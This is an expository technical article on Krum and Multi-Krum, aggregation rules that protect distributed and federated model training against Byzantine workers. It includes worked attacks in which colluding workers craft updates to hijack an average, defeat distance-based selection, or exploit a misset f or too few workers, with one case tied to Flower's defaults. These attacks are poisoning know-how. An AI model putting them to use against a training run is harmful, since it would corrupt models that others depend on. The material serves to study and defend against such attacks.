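# Krum and Multi-Krum: choosing client updates by their distance to one another

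## Training with workers that cannot be trusted

Krum is a rule for combining the contributions of many computers that train one machine-learning model together, when some of them may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. In each round, every computer sends a central server a vector, a list of numbers representing a proposed change to the model. The server would ordinarily average these vectors, but under Krum it keeps only the one that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several of the vectors that do best on the same measure. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, argued that Krum was the first rule for this setting with a proof of resilience against arbitrary misbehaviour by some of the machines.

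Developers spread training over many machines because the models and data have become too large for one. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint version of the work on Krum, reports that Google had used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier as early as 2012. With more machines, it is more likely that at least one will misbehave. The paper lists mostly mundane causes (software bugs, network delays, skewed local data) and mentions deliberate attackers last.

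### One round of training

A model has a list x of d adjustable numbers, called parameters, where d runs to billions in large language models. A cost function Q(x) measures how badly the model does on the training data, and training means lowering Q. The gradient of Q at x is a list of d numbers that gives the direction in which Q rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers Q. Computing the gradient exactly would require a pass over all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch.

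In the distributed version one server holds the parameters and n workers compute the estimates. Round t goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all the workers.
2. Worker i draws a mini-batch, computes a gradient estimate Vᵢ at xₜ and sends it back. This vector is the worker's update.
3. The server combines the n updates with a function F, the aggregation rule, and takes a step:

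xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The number γₜ is the step size. F is usually the average, because each estimate is off by a random amount and averaging partly cancels these errors. Krum uses a different F and leaves the rest of the round unchanged.

### Federated learning and open training runs

In a data centre, one company owns all the workers. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) described a setting where no single company owns them all, and named it federated learning. They had in mind phones, which hold photos and typed messages that would make good training data but that their owners may not want to upload. So the data stay on the phone, which the paper calls a client, and the client sends the server only an update.

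Phones also have slow connections; McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less. They therefore had each client do more work between messages. The server sends the model to a random fraction of the clients. Each client takes several steps of SGD on its own data and returns the resulting model. The server then averages the returned models, counting each in proportion to the number of training examples its client holds. Each client in effect contributes a change to the model's weights (its parameters): the difference between the model it received and the model it returned. If every client takes a single step, averaging the models is equivalent to averaging the gradients. With more steps, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronized SGD. It relies on all clients starting from the same weights. Averaging two digit-recognition networks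 gave a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but a better model than either when they had started from the same weights.

The server still receives one vector of length d from each participant, but the statistics of those vectors change a good deal. The 2017 analysis of Krum assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, whose mean is the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this holds if every worker samples uniformly from the same data. It does not hold for phones, because one person's messages are not a representative sample of everyone's, and two honest clients may send updates that differ for reasons other than chance. McMahan and colleagues made these differences in client data a central concern of their paper, but they put clients that "send corrupted updates" outside its scope.

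More recent projects let strangers take part in training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet links, and anyone with the required hardware (at least eight high-end GPUs) could join or leave. Each participant takes 30 local steps and then sends a heavily compressed version of the change in its weights. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Covenant-72B's defence relies on a validator with access to training data, whereas Krum uses only the updates. The validator tests a sample of the submissions by measuring whether each one lowers the model's error on small batches, and decides which participants' updates enter the average.

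### Byzantine workers

A participant that may do anything at all is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. The traitors stand for components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. The paper proves that with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

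Distributed training with a server is a different problem, because the workers need not agree on anything among themselves. Up to f of the n workers may be Byzantine, meaning they may send any vector, and the server does not know which ones they are. All other workers are honest. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule, see the honest workers' updates before choosing their own, and can coordinate. A Byzantine worker that sends nothing gains no special advantage, since the server counts a missing update as the zero vector.

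Other parts of the model favour the defender. The server is reliable, and the preprint suggests replicating it by standard methods so that it is not a single point of failure. Rounds are synchronous, so the server can wait for every worker and compare updates computed at the same parameters. Byzantine workers can affect training only through the vectors they send. Their number is also limited, and *Brief Announcement* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) puts the limit for Krum at half of the workers as n grows large.

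Few real attackers would see every honest update in a round. Assuming that they do makes the guarantee stronger, since a rule that withstands an all-knowing coalition also withstands a weaker one, or a machine with a broken memory chip. Assumptions on the defender's side limit the guarantee, because a proof that uses them no longer applies where they fail. For example, a proof that assumes identically distributed data does not apply to phones, whose data is not identically distributed.

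Distributed computing already had a standard solution to Byzantine failures, in which all machines carry out the same steps and keep identical copies of the result. Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of applying it to training and rejected both. If all workers process the same sample, nobody saves any work, which defeats the purpose of using many machines. If they only vote on which update to apply, they cannot check that the winning update came from real data. That leaves the aggregation rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) poses the task in the same way nine years later, as combining the inputs of honest and Byzantine workers "without knowing which is which". It also cites work suggesting that attackers can use bad gradients and bad training data largely interchangeably, which would make robust aggregation relevant even to training on one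 machine.

### Why one worker can control an average

Suppose the server computes a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with fixed weights that are all different from zero. The plain average is the case in which every weight is 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector the attacker would like the server to use. The worker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the server obtains

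λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁ + λₙVₙ = U.

This is the first lemma of Blanchard and colleagues, with its full proof. The survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same attack on the plain average. If the honest gradients sum to g and the attacker wants the average to be g′, the single Byzantine node among M nodes sends M·g′ − g.

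A server might train a model with one parameter by averaging the updates from five workers. Four honest workers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 4. The fifth worker is an attacker who wants the average to be −1, a step in the wrong direction, and so sends 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9. The average is then (4 − 9)/5 = −1. The attacker can keep the model from ever learning by repeating this in every round.

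Reducing the suspect worker's weight does not help, because the attacker can send a proportionally larger vector. A weight of zero would help, but the server would already have to know whom to exclude. The lemma also covers federated averaging, whose weights are fixed and non-zero. An attacker must know the other updates to make the average exactly U, but not to wreck the training. In the example, a value of −1,000 drags the average to about −199, and small changes in the honest values barely affect this result.

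The lemma does not cover rules whose weights depend on the updates. Lidin and colleagues use such a rule as a secondary defence in Covenant-72B, where they scale contributions relative to their median length so that no participant can dominate the sum by submitting a very large one. An attacker can then no longer control the sum, but still chooses the direction of one bounded share of it. If several Byzantine workers push in the same direction, their shares add up.

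### Gradient noise

In the small example, −9 stands out and is easy to discard. But honest workers draw different mini-batches, so their updates differ too. If they all sent the same vector, the server could use whichever vector the majority sent. Because their updates vary, the server has to distinguish an attack from ordinary variation, and the more variation there is, the harder an attack is to detect.

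Let g be the true gradient and G an honest update, a random vector with mean g. The gradient noise is the difference G − g, and its expected squared length is

E‖G − g‖² = dσ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of a typical coordinate, and √d·σ is the typical length of the whole noise vector. The factor √d matters in large models. With a million parameters and a σ of 0.01, the noise has a length of about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the true gradient has length 1, each honest update is mostly noise.

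Larger mini-batches reduce it. Say the gradient on one randomly drawn example has mean g and an expected squared error of s². A worker that averages b independent examples adds up b such errors and divides the sum by b. Independent errors have no correlation, so the expected squared length of their sum is b·s², and dividing the vector by b divides its squared length by b²:

b·s² / b² = s² / b.

Making a mini-batch b times larger, whatever its starting size, divides the variance by b and the standard deviation σ by √b. In the example above, a batch 100 times larger reduces the length of the noise from 10 to 1.

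Halving the noise in a gradient estimate by enlarging the mini-batch takes four times the computation. The review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) adds that taking proportionally longer steps does not always make up for the extra computation, although graphics processors handle large batches efficiently. Krum may need the larger batches anyway, because its 2017 guarantee holds only where the true gradient is large compared with the noise. Blanchard and colleagues recommend mini-batches for meeting that condition "to a certain extent".

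Averaging 20 honest updates divides the variance by 20, just as a batch 20 times larger would. A server that keeps only one update loses this reduction, whether or not the round includes an attacker. Multi-Krum is meant to recover some of it.

### Authors and name

Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Julien Stainer proposed Krum in 2017 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. They named it after the khan who ruled Bulgaria until 814 and made war on the Byzantine Empire.

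## Krum's rule worked through with seven workers

A single far-off vector can move an average anywhere. A server can avoid this by using just one of the updates it received, unaltered, but it then needs a way to choose which one. Blanchard and colleagues considered two simpler rules before they settled on Krum, but attackers can defeat one and the other takes too long to compute.

Suppose seven workers train a model with one parameter, so each update is a single number. Five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. Their mean, the honest average, is 1.08, which the server would use if it could identify the honest workers. The other two workers are Byzantine, and the server has set f = 2.

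### The smallest total distance

The server could choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Honest updates cluster around the true gradient, so an update in the middle of the cluster is close to most of the rest. If both attackers send −5, the plain average is −0.66, a step in the wrong direction. The total-distance rule selects 0.8, the honest update nearest to the attackers, so they have some influence, but the step still has the right sign.

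The attackers do much better if they divide the work. One of them sends −100. The other sends the mean of the remaining six updates:

(0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5 − 100) / 6 = −15.77.

The total squared distance from −15.77 to the other updates is about 8,515. The best honest update, 0.8, has a total of about 10,436, because it is so far from −100. The server therefore selects −15.77.

This works because of an identity that holds for any vector U. Write V̄ for the average of all n updates, which Blanchard and colleagues call the barycentre. Then

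Σ‖U − Vᵢ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + Σ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖².

The last sum does not depend on U, so the update with the smallest total is the one closest to the average. With f attackers, f − 1 can move the average wherever they like, and the last can send exactly that average and be selected. A lone attacker cannot do both. If one of seven workers sends a vector far from the honest cluster, the average moves only one-seventh of the way towards it, and the honest updates stay closer to the average than the attacker's does.

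Squaring the distances changes the result here. Blanchard and colleagues describe the rule with plain distances in their introduction, but the barycentre argument applies only to squared ones. With plain distances, −15.77 has a total of 168.5, so Krum would instead choose 0.9, the median of the seven numbers, which has a total of 118.7. Statisticians call the point with the smallest sum of distances to the others the medoid. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning* (2025) discusses the medoid together with GeoMed, an aggregation rule that researchers often treat as resilient in the 2017 sense, although there is no formal proof that it is.

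### The tightest group

The other rule relies on the honest majority. The server looks at every possible group of n − f updates and finds the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between a group's two most distant members. With seven workers and f = 2, there are 21 groups of five. The honest group has a diameter of 0.7. When both attackers send −5, every other group contains at least one −5 and has a diameter of 6.0 or more. The server can then average the group with the smallest diameter, which here gives 1.08, the average of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists this method as minimum diameter averaging.

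This rule also withstands the attack with −100 and −15.77, since any group that includes either value is wide. But the server has to search every possible group in every round. With 50 workers, there are 1,225 groups if f = 2, which is manageable, but about 108 trillion if f = 23. If f is a fixed share of n, the number of groups grows exponentially with n, which is why Blanchard and colleagues rejected the rule.

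### The rule itself

Krum also leaves the most distant updates out of account, but it examines only n groups, one around each update. It works as follows.

1. Compute the squared distance ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² between every pair of updates.
2. For each update Vᵢ, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it. These are its neighbours.
3. Add up the squared distances from Vᵢ to its neighbours. The sum is its score, s(i).
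4. Return the update with the lowest score. If several updates tie, return the one from the worker with the lowest identifier.

With n = 7 and f = 2, each update has 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. When both attackers send −5, the scores are these:

| Update | Its three neighbours | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 | 0.11 |
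| 1.0 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 | **0.09** |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.5 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.36 | 0.70 |
| −5 (each of the two) | −5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 + 33.64 + 34.81 | 68.45 |

Krum returns 1.0. The two attackers send identical updates, but each score uses the three nearest neighbours, so an attacker's score also includes two honest updates at a distance of almost 6.

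Being a neighbour is not always mutual. The update 0.9 is a neighbour of 1.5 because no other update is closer to 1.5, but 1.5 is not a neighbour of 0.9 because three other updates are closer to 0.9. So an update on the edge of the honest cluster gets a worse score than one in the middle, even though nothing is wrong with it.

When the attackers send −100 and −15.77, the honest updates' scores do not change, because neither value is among the neighbours of any honest update. The update −15.77 now scores 833, and −100 scores about 27,437.

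| Byzantine updates | Plain average | Smallest total squared distance | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 and −5 | −0.66 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| −100 and −15.77 | −15.77 | −15.77 | 1.0 |

Krum's output differs from the honest average by 0.08 in both cases.

Real updates have d coordinates instead of one, so the squared distance between two of them is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The rest of the procedure is the same. Krum uses only these distances and the number f, so it does not require the true gradient or the size of the noise.

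### Why n must exceed 2f + 2

Blanchard and colleagues assume that n is greater than 2f + 2, a condition that comes from counting neighbours. Other papers often write this condition as n ≥ 2f + 3, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) does.

Each update has n − f − 2 neighbours, and at most f of them are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. This minimum is 1 or more exactly when n exceeds 2f + 2, and it is 1 for seven workers and f = 2. A Byzantine update cannot be its own neighbour, so it has at least one more honest neighbour than this minimum, which is why each −5 had two.

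The score of an honest update counts the nearest n − f − 2 of the n − 1 other updates, which leaves f + 1 non-neighbours. Only f workers are Byzantine, so at least one non-neighbour is honest, and every neighbour, Byzantine or not, lies at least as close as that one. For the update 1.0, the non-neighbours are the two attackers and 1.5, which is 0.5 away. Whatever the attackers send, 1.0 cannot have a neighbour farther away than 0.5, so the distances between honest updates limit how high the attackers can push its score.

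Krum can select a Byzantine update only if its score is no higher than every honest update's score. Distances between honest updates limit the honest scores, and the Byzantine score includes the distance to at least one honest update. A selected Byzantine update must therefore lie near an honest one. Blanchard and colleagues use this argument to prove a guarantee about the rule's expected output.

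The attackers can still get Krum to choose a Byzantine update under these conditions. If both send 1.4, each of their updates is at distance 0 from the other, 0.1 from the update 1.5 and 0.2 from the update 1.2. Its score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, lower than the 0.09 of the update 1.0. Krum then returns 1.4, though this value lies inside the honest range.

Krum loses this protection when there are too few workers. Without the honest workers who sent 0.8 and 1.5, n = 5 while f is still 2, so each update has 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 neighbour. The two attackers at −5 are each other's neighbour and score 0. The best honest updates, 0.9 and 1.0, score 0.01, so Krum returns −5. It would return −5,000,000 if both attackers sent that instead. The same attack works whenever n = 2f + 1 and f is at least 2, because each update then has f − 1 neighbours, and each attacker has exactly f − 1 accomplices sending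 the same value.

With one more worker, n = 2f + 2, the group of identical attackers is one member too small, and this attack fails. The 2017 proof still doesn't cover this case, because it divides by n − 2f − 2, which is zero here. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a looser condition would work.

The condition allows these values:

| Workers n | Largest f | Largest f as a share of n | Neighbours per update at that f |
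|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 29% | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 5 |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 |
| 50 | 23 | 46% | 25 |
| 100 | 48 | 48% | 50 |

The extra 2 in the formula restricts small groups the most. Krum needs five workers to tolerate one Byzantine worker, but in a group of a hundred it can tolerate nearly half being Byzantine.

### One more neighbour in later definitions

Several later papers define Krum differently and require only that n be greater than 2f. Allouah and colleagues call their version a "slight adaptation" of the original. When scoring an update, they discard the f most distant updates instead of f + 1, and sum over the n − f nearest, including the update itself. Its distance to itself is zero, so only n − f − 1 other updates contribute to the sum, one more than in the 2017 version. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*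 (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) also counts the n − f nearest.

Bareilles and colleagues also use this neighbourhood and say the result is the same as the original. However, the 2017 text counts n − f − 2 others, not n − f − 1, and the difference can change the winner. If the honest value 1.5 in the seven-worker example is changed to 1.7 and the attackers again send −5, 1.0 wins with a score of 0.09 when three neighbours are counted. With four, the score for 1.0 also includes its squared distance to 1.7 and rises to 0.58, so 1.2 wins with 0.54.

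The 2017 rule set to f counts the same number of others, n − f − 2, as the newer rule set to f + 1. Substituting f + 1 for f in the newer condition, n > 2f, gives the 2017 condition, n > 2f + 2. The stricter requirement therefore comes from the original definition and its proof. Under the newer definition, each value for the largest f in the table above rises by one.

With five workers and two attackers at −5, the extra neighbour keeps the server from choosing an attacker's update. Each attacker's score now includes its squared distance to one honest update and comes to 34.81, so 1.0 wins with a score of 0.05. No version could tolerate a much larger share of attackers, because resilience is impossible in general once half the workers are Byzantine, as Allouah and colleagues point out.

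### Setting f too low or too high

The server does not know how many workers are Byzantine, so f is a guess. *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning* treats f as a hyperparameter, a setting the operator picks before training, and describes it as the expected number of Byzantine vectors.

If f is too low, Krum counts too many neighbours, and distant updates get back into the honest scores. Suppose the attackers also control the worker that sent 1.5, so that three of the seven are Byzantine, and the operator has set f = 0. Each update now has five neighbours. Two attackers send −100 and the third sends −24. An honest update has only three honest colleagues, so its neighbours must include −24 and one of the −100s. The best honest score is that of 0.8:

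0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 615.04 + 10,160.64 = 10,775.89.

The neighbours of −24 are the four honest updates and one −100. Its score is 2,495.09 + 5,776 = 8,271.09, and it wins. This is the barycentre trick again. The farther out the two decoys are, the farther out the third attacker can be and still win, without limit. With f = 2, the server would have counted three neighbours, and 1.0 would have won with a score of 0.09. Setting f = 2 works against three attackers because the 2017 rule discards f + 1 updates.

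Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a rule that is robust against f attackers may become arbitrarily inaccurate when there are more than f. Their counterexample is the trimmed mean, which removes the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. An extra attacker's extreme value survives the trimming and pulls the average toward it.

Setting f too high is a milder mistake as long as n stays above 2f, but it costs accuracy. Krum then counts fewer neighbours, and a few updates that happen to lie close together can win even if they are far from the honest average. Let q be the actual number of attackers, with q no larger than f. For the newer definition of Krum, Chen and colleagues show that the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most

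6(n − q) / (n − q − f)

times the variance of the honest updates. With 20 workers and 2 attackers, this factor is 6.75 if the operator sets f = 2, and 12 if the operator plays safe with f = 9. These are upper limits, and the error in an actual training run may grow less.

No rule can avoid this increase entirely, though. Chen and colleagues also prove that the worst-case factor of a rule robust against f attackers cannot be smaller than f / (n − q − f), even when only q attackers are present. In the same example, this lower bound rises from 0.125 to 1. They advise operators never to underestimate the number of attackers and to overestimate it as little as possible. An operator who can only guess should therefore guess high, while staying within the limit on n.

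Setting f above that limit makes Krum easier to attack. With seven workers and f = 4, Krum scores each update by its distance to only its nearest neighbour. Two attackers who both send −5 therefore score 0 and win, even though the server was set to expect four attackers.

Software may not prevent either mistake. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), part of a widely used federated learning framework called Flower, sets the number of malicious workers to 0 unless the user changes it. The code follows the 2017 definition with n − f − 2 neighbours, but if this number drops below 1, it continues with one neighbour. The selection function does not check that n exceeds 2f + 2.

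Flower also sets n to the number of valid replies in the current round, but f stays at the value the user chose. With seven clients and f = 2, the condition is met when all seven reply. If two honest clients lose their connection, five replies remain and Krum scores each update by its distance to only one neighbour. Two attackers can then get their update chosen by sending identical copies.

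## The 2017 guarantee and its proof

Krum can pick a Byzantine update, as it did when two attackers both sent 1.4, so Blanchard and colleagues could not prove that it always picks an honest one. Instead, they proved that if the gradient noise is small enough compared with the true gradient, Krum's output, averaged over the workers' random mini-batches, points roughly along the true gradient, whatever the Byzantine workers send. From this they derived a theorem about training as a whole.

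### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

As before, honest updates are independent draws of a random vector G with mean g, the true gradient. Let F be the output of the aggregation rule and α an angle of at least 0° and less than 90°. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions against every choice the attackers could make:

1. Direction: ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖², and the right-hand side is greater than zero.
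2. Moments: for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the moments of G, where the orders in each product add up to r. For r = 4, for example, E‖G‖⁴ and E‖G‖²·E‖G‖² may both appear.

The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. A small step of size γ against F changes the cost by about −γ⟨F, g⟩, so the direction condition means the cost falls on average. The expected fall is at least 1 − sin α times the fall from a step using the exact gradient. This lower bound is half the exact-gradient fall at α = 30°, about 13% at 60°, and almost nothing close to 90°.

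If the expected output lies in a ball of radius r < ‖g‖ around the tip of the true gradient g, its inner product with g is at least (‖g‖ − r)·‖g‖, the value at the point of the ball nearest the origin. Setting sin α = r/‖g‖ turns this bound into (1 − sin α)·‖g‖². A line from the origin tangent to the ball makes an angle α with g, so α is the largest angle that any vector in the ball can make with the true gradient.

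The moment condition is needed because a rule can be right on average and still useless. Suppose the true gradient of a one-parameter model is 1, and a rule returns 1,001 in half of the rounds and −999 in the other half. The mean is exactly 1, so the rule meets the direction condition with α = 0, but every step is about a thousand times too long. Because the cost surface is curved, a step also changes the cost by an amount that grows with γ²‖F‖², which can outweigh the gain from the right average direction. Blanchard and colleagues need the third and fourth moments to show that the parameters cannot grow without bound. In that part of the proof, they track a quantity that contains ‖x‖⁴, so a step adds terms of up to γ⁴‖F‖⁴.

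Attackers cannot raise the bounds on the moments, because the bounds depend only on the distribution of honest gradients. If all honest gradients double in length, the bound on the r-th moment grows by a factor of 2ʳ, as does the r-th moment of the honest gradients themselves.

Researchers still use the definition. In *FORTA*, Shahul and Harshan (2025) applied it to a modified Krum for a server that sees only the differences between updates, with slight distortion, though they quote only the direction condition. Bareilles and colleagues describe a later notion as the currently accepted one. It compares a rule's output with the average of the honest updates in the worst case, and Allouah and colleagues showed that it implies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience.

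### How small the noise must be

Proposition 1 of Blanchard and colleagues concerns Krum itself. Let n be greater than 2f + 2, and define

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

If η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖, then Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, with

sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖.

In the picture above, the ball around g has radius η·√d·σ. The typical length of the noise in one update is √d·σ, so the true gradient must be more than η times as long as the noise. With 20 workers and f = 6, the expression in the outer brackets is 14 + (72 + 468)/6 = 104, so η = √208, or about 14.4.

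| Workers n | f | η | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 6.5 | 42.4 |
| 20 | 6 | 14.4 | 208 |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 808 |
| 100 | 30 | 59.3 | 3,516 |
| 100 | 48 | 346 | 120,008 |

The square matters because it determines the mini-batch. With s² again the expected squared error on a single example, the noise has length s/√b, and the condition becomes

b > η² · (s/‖g‖)².

Suppose the error in a gradient computed from one example is typically as long as the true gradient. With 20 workers and f = 6, each honest worker needs more than 208 examples per round. If the error is ten times as long as the true gradient, each worker needs more than 20,800 examples, or more than 416,000 across all 20, although the server applies only one worker's update.

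A batch just above this threshold gives an α just below 90°, which guarantees almost no progress. An angle of 30° requires sin α = 1/2, and therefore a batch four times as large, or 83,200 examples per worker. The required batch also grows during training, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum, while the error in single-example gradient estimates usually does not. Each time the gradient halves, the required batch quadruples.

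Adding honest workers helps only at first. With f fixed at 6, η² falls from 208 for 20 workers to 168 for 30, then rises to about 279 for 100. For large n and a fixed f, η grows like the square root of n. Blanchard and colleagues state that η grows at order n when f is proportional to n. This holds for a fixed share below one half, such as the 30% in two rows of the table. At the largest permitted f, however, the denominator n − 2f − 2 is 1 or 2 for any n, and η grows like n to the power 1.5.

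Much of this is an artefact of the proof. The table gives 6.3 for a group with no attackers, but Krum's expected output in that case is exactly g if the noise is symmetric around g, because reflecting all the updates through g leaves every distance unchanged and reflects Krum's choice. Other rules have smaller constants under the same definition. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, proved resilience for the median taken separately in each coordinate with a factor of √(n − f), which is 3.7 for 20 workers and f = 6. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether Krum's factor could be smaller, and later proofs gave bounds that do not grow with n when the share of attackers is fixed.

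### From a low score to a short distance

The proof compares Krum's output with M, the average of the honest updates among the chosen update's neighbours. Every update has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, so there is always at least one to average.

If the chosen update is honest, say Vᵢ, its squared distance to M is at most the average of its squared distances to those honest neighbours. This is Jensen's inequality, by which the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Two independent honest updates have an expected squared distance of 2dσ², because each contributes dσ² of noise. The honest neighbours are not a random sample of the honest updates, but they are the nearest ones, so their average distance can only be smaller. Any of the n − f honest workers might be the chosen one, and Blanchard and colleagues simply add up the bound over all of them:

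(n − f)·2dσ².

The guarantee is harder to prove when Krum chooses a Byzantine update, since attackers can give their vectors any distribution, even one that depends on the honest updates. For this case, the proof uses the score of the chosen update.

1. Krum picked the Byzantine update Bₖ, so its score is no higher than the score of any honest update Vᵢ.
2. The score of Bₖ includes its squared distances to at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours. Leaving out its distances to other Byzantine updates only makes the sum smaller. The average squared distance from Bₖ to its honest neighbours is therefore at most s(i)/(n − 2f − 2), where s(i) is the score of Vᵢ.
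3. The honest neighbours of Vᵢ number at most n − f − 2, and their expected contribution to s(i) is at most (n − f − 2)·2dσ².
4. Vᵢ may also have up to f Byzantine neighbours. But, as in the seven-worker example, some honest non-neighbour lies at least as far away as any of them, so the squared distance to this distant honest update limits what each one contributes.
5. Which honest update plays this part depends on the data and on the attackers. Its expected squared distance can exceed 2dσ², so the proof replaces it with the sum over all the other honest updates, (n − f − 1)·2dσ².

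For one Byzantine worker, the expected squared distance to M is then at most

( (n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) · 2dσ².

Blanchard and colleagues multiply this by f, because Krum might choose the update from any of the f Byzantine workers, and add the bound for honest choices. The total is η²·dσ². With 20 workers and f = 6, η² is 208. Honest choices contribute 28 and Byzantine choices 180, of which 156 comes from the distant honest update in steps 4 and 5.

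The bound in step 2 is loose in the seven-worker example. When both attackers send 1.4, Krum returns 1.4, whose honest neighbours are 1.2 and 1.5. Their average M is 1.35, so the squared distance from 1.4 to M is 0.0025. The honest update 1.0 has a score of 0.09, and since n − 2f − 2 = 1, the bound is also 0.09, which is 36 times the actual squared distance.

The moment condition follows from the same inequalities. The length of a chosen Byzantine update is at most its distance to M plus the length of M, and both are at most a constant times the sum of the lengths of the honest updates. Expanding the r-th power of this sum gives products of honest lengths. Because honest updates are independent, the expectation of each product is a product of moments of G, so the bound has the form the definition allows.

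### A gap in the first inequality

All of this concerns the distance between Krum's output and M, but the proposition concerns the distance to g. Blanchard and colleagues connect the two in the first line of their proof:

‖E Krum − g‖² ≤ ‖E(Krum − M)‖².

This would be true if M had mean g. The paper notes that every honest update has mean g, which is correct for any honest worker fixed in advance. But M averages only the honest updates that happen to lie near the chosen one, and the attackers can influence which update is chosen. In the example above, M is 1.35, while the honest average is 1.08.

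A small case shows that the inequality can fail. There are five workers, one of them Byzantine, and each honest worker sends 9 or 11 with equal probability, so g = 10 and dσ² = 1. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update has two neighbours and η is √18, or about 4.2. The gradient is longer than that, so the proposition applies. The Byzantine worker waits for the honest updates, then sends 11.

If at least two of the four honest workers have sent 11, there are now three or more copies of 11, each with a score of 0, while any 9 scores at least 4. Krum returns 11. If at most one honest worker has sent 11, there are three or four copies of 9 and Krum returns 9. At least two of the four workers send 11 with probability 11/16, so the expected output is

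(11 × 11 + 5 × 9)/16 = 10.375.

In each of these cases, the chosen update's neighbours have the same value as the update itself, so Krum − M and the right-hand side of the inequality are both zero. The left-hand side is 0.375², or about 0.14.

This does not refute the proposition, which only claims that the squared distance is at most 18 here. It means that the proof needs another term, for the distance between the mean of M and g. That term is easy to limit. The squared distance from M to g is at most the average of ‖Vⱼ − g‖² over the honest neighbours. There are at least n − 2f − 2 of these, and their sum is at most the sum over all n − f honest workers. Hence

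E‖M − g‖² ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f − 2) · dσ².

By the triangle inequality, the expected output then lies within

( η + √( (n − f)/(n − 2f − 2) ) ) · √d·σ

of the true gradient. For 20 workers and f = 6, the factor rises from 14.4 to 15.9.

In *Phocas*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) in effect made this repair, though they credit the result to Blanchard and colleagues and mention no error. They take the 2017 calculation as a bound on the distance between Krum's output and M, and add the distance from M to g separately. They combine the two distances more loosely, which replaces η² with 2η² + 2(n − f) and gives a factor of about 21.1 in the same case. Their bound is also stronger because it covers the mean squared distance of the output itself from g, not just the distance of its mean. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, from the same year, Xie and colleagues restate the proposition with the original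 η. One of the three conference reviewers of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues had written that they did not verify the analysis.

The original constant can mostly survive the repair, because the 2017 calculation is wasteful elsewhere. It treats honest and Byzantine choices separately and adds up a bound for every worker, although Krum picks only one update per round. The separation is unnecessary. Whoever sent the chosen update, its score is no higher than that of any fixed honest update, so steps 2 to 5 apply to all choices at once. The expected squared distance from the output to M is then at most

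2 · ( (n − f − 2) + f(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) · dσ².

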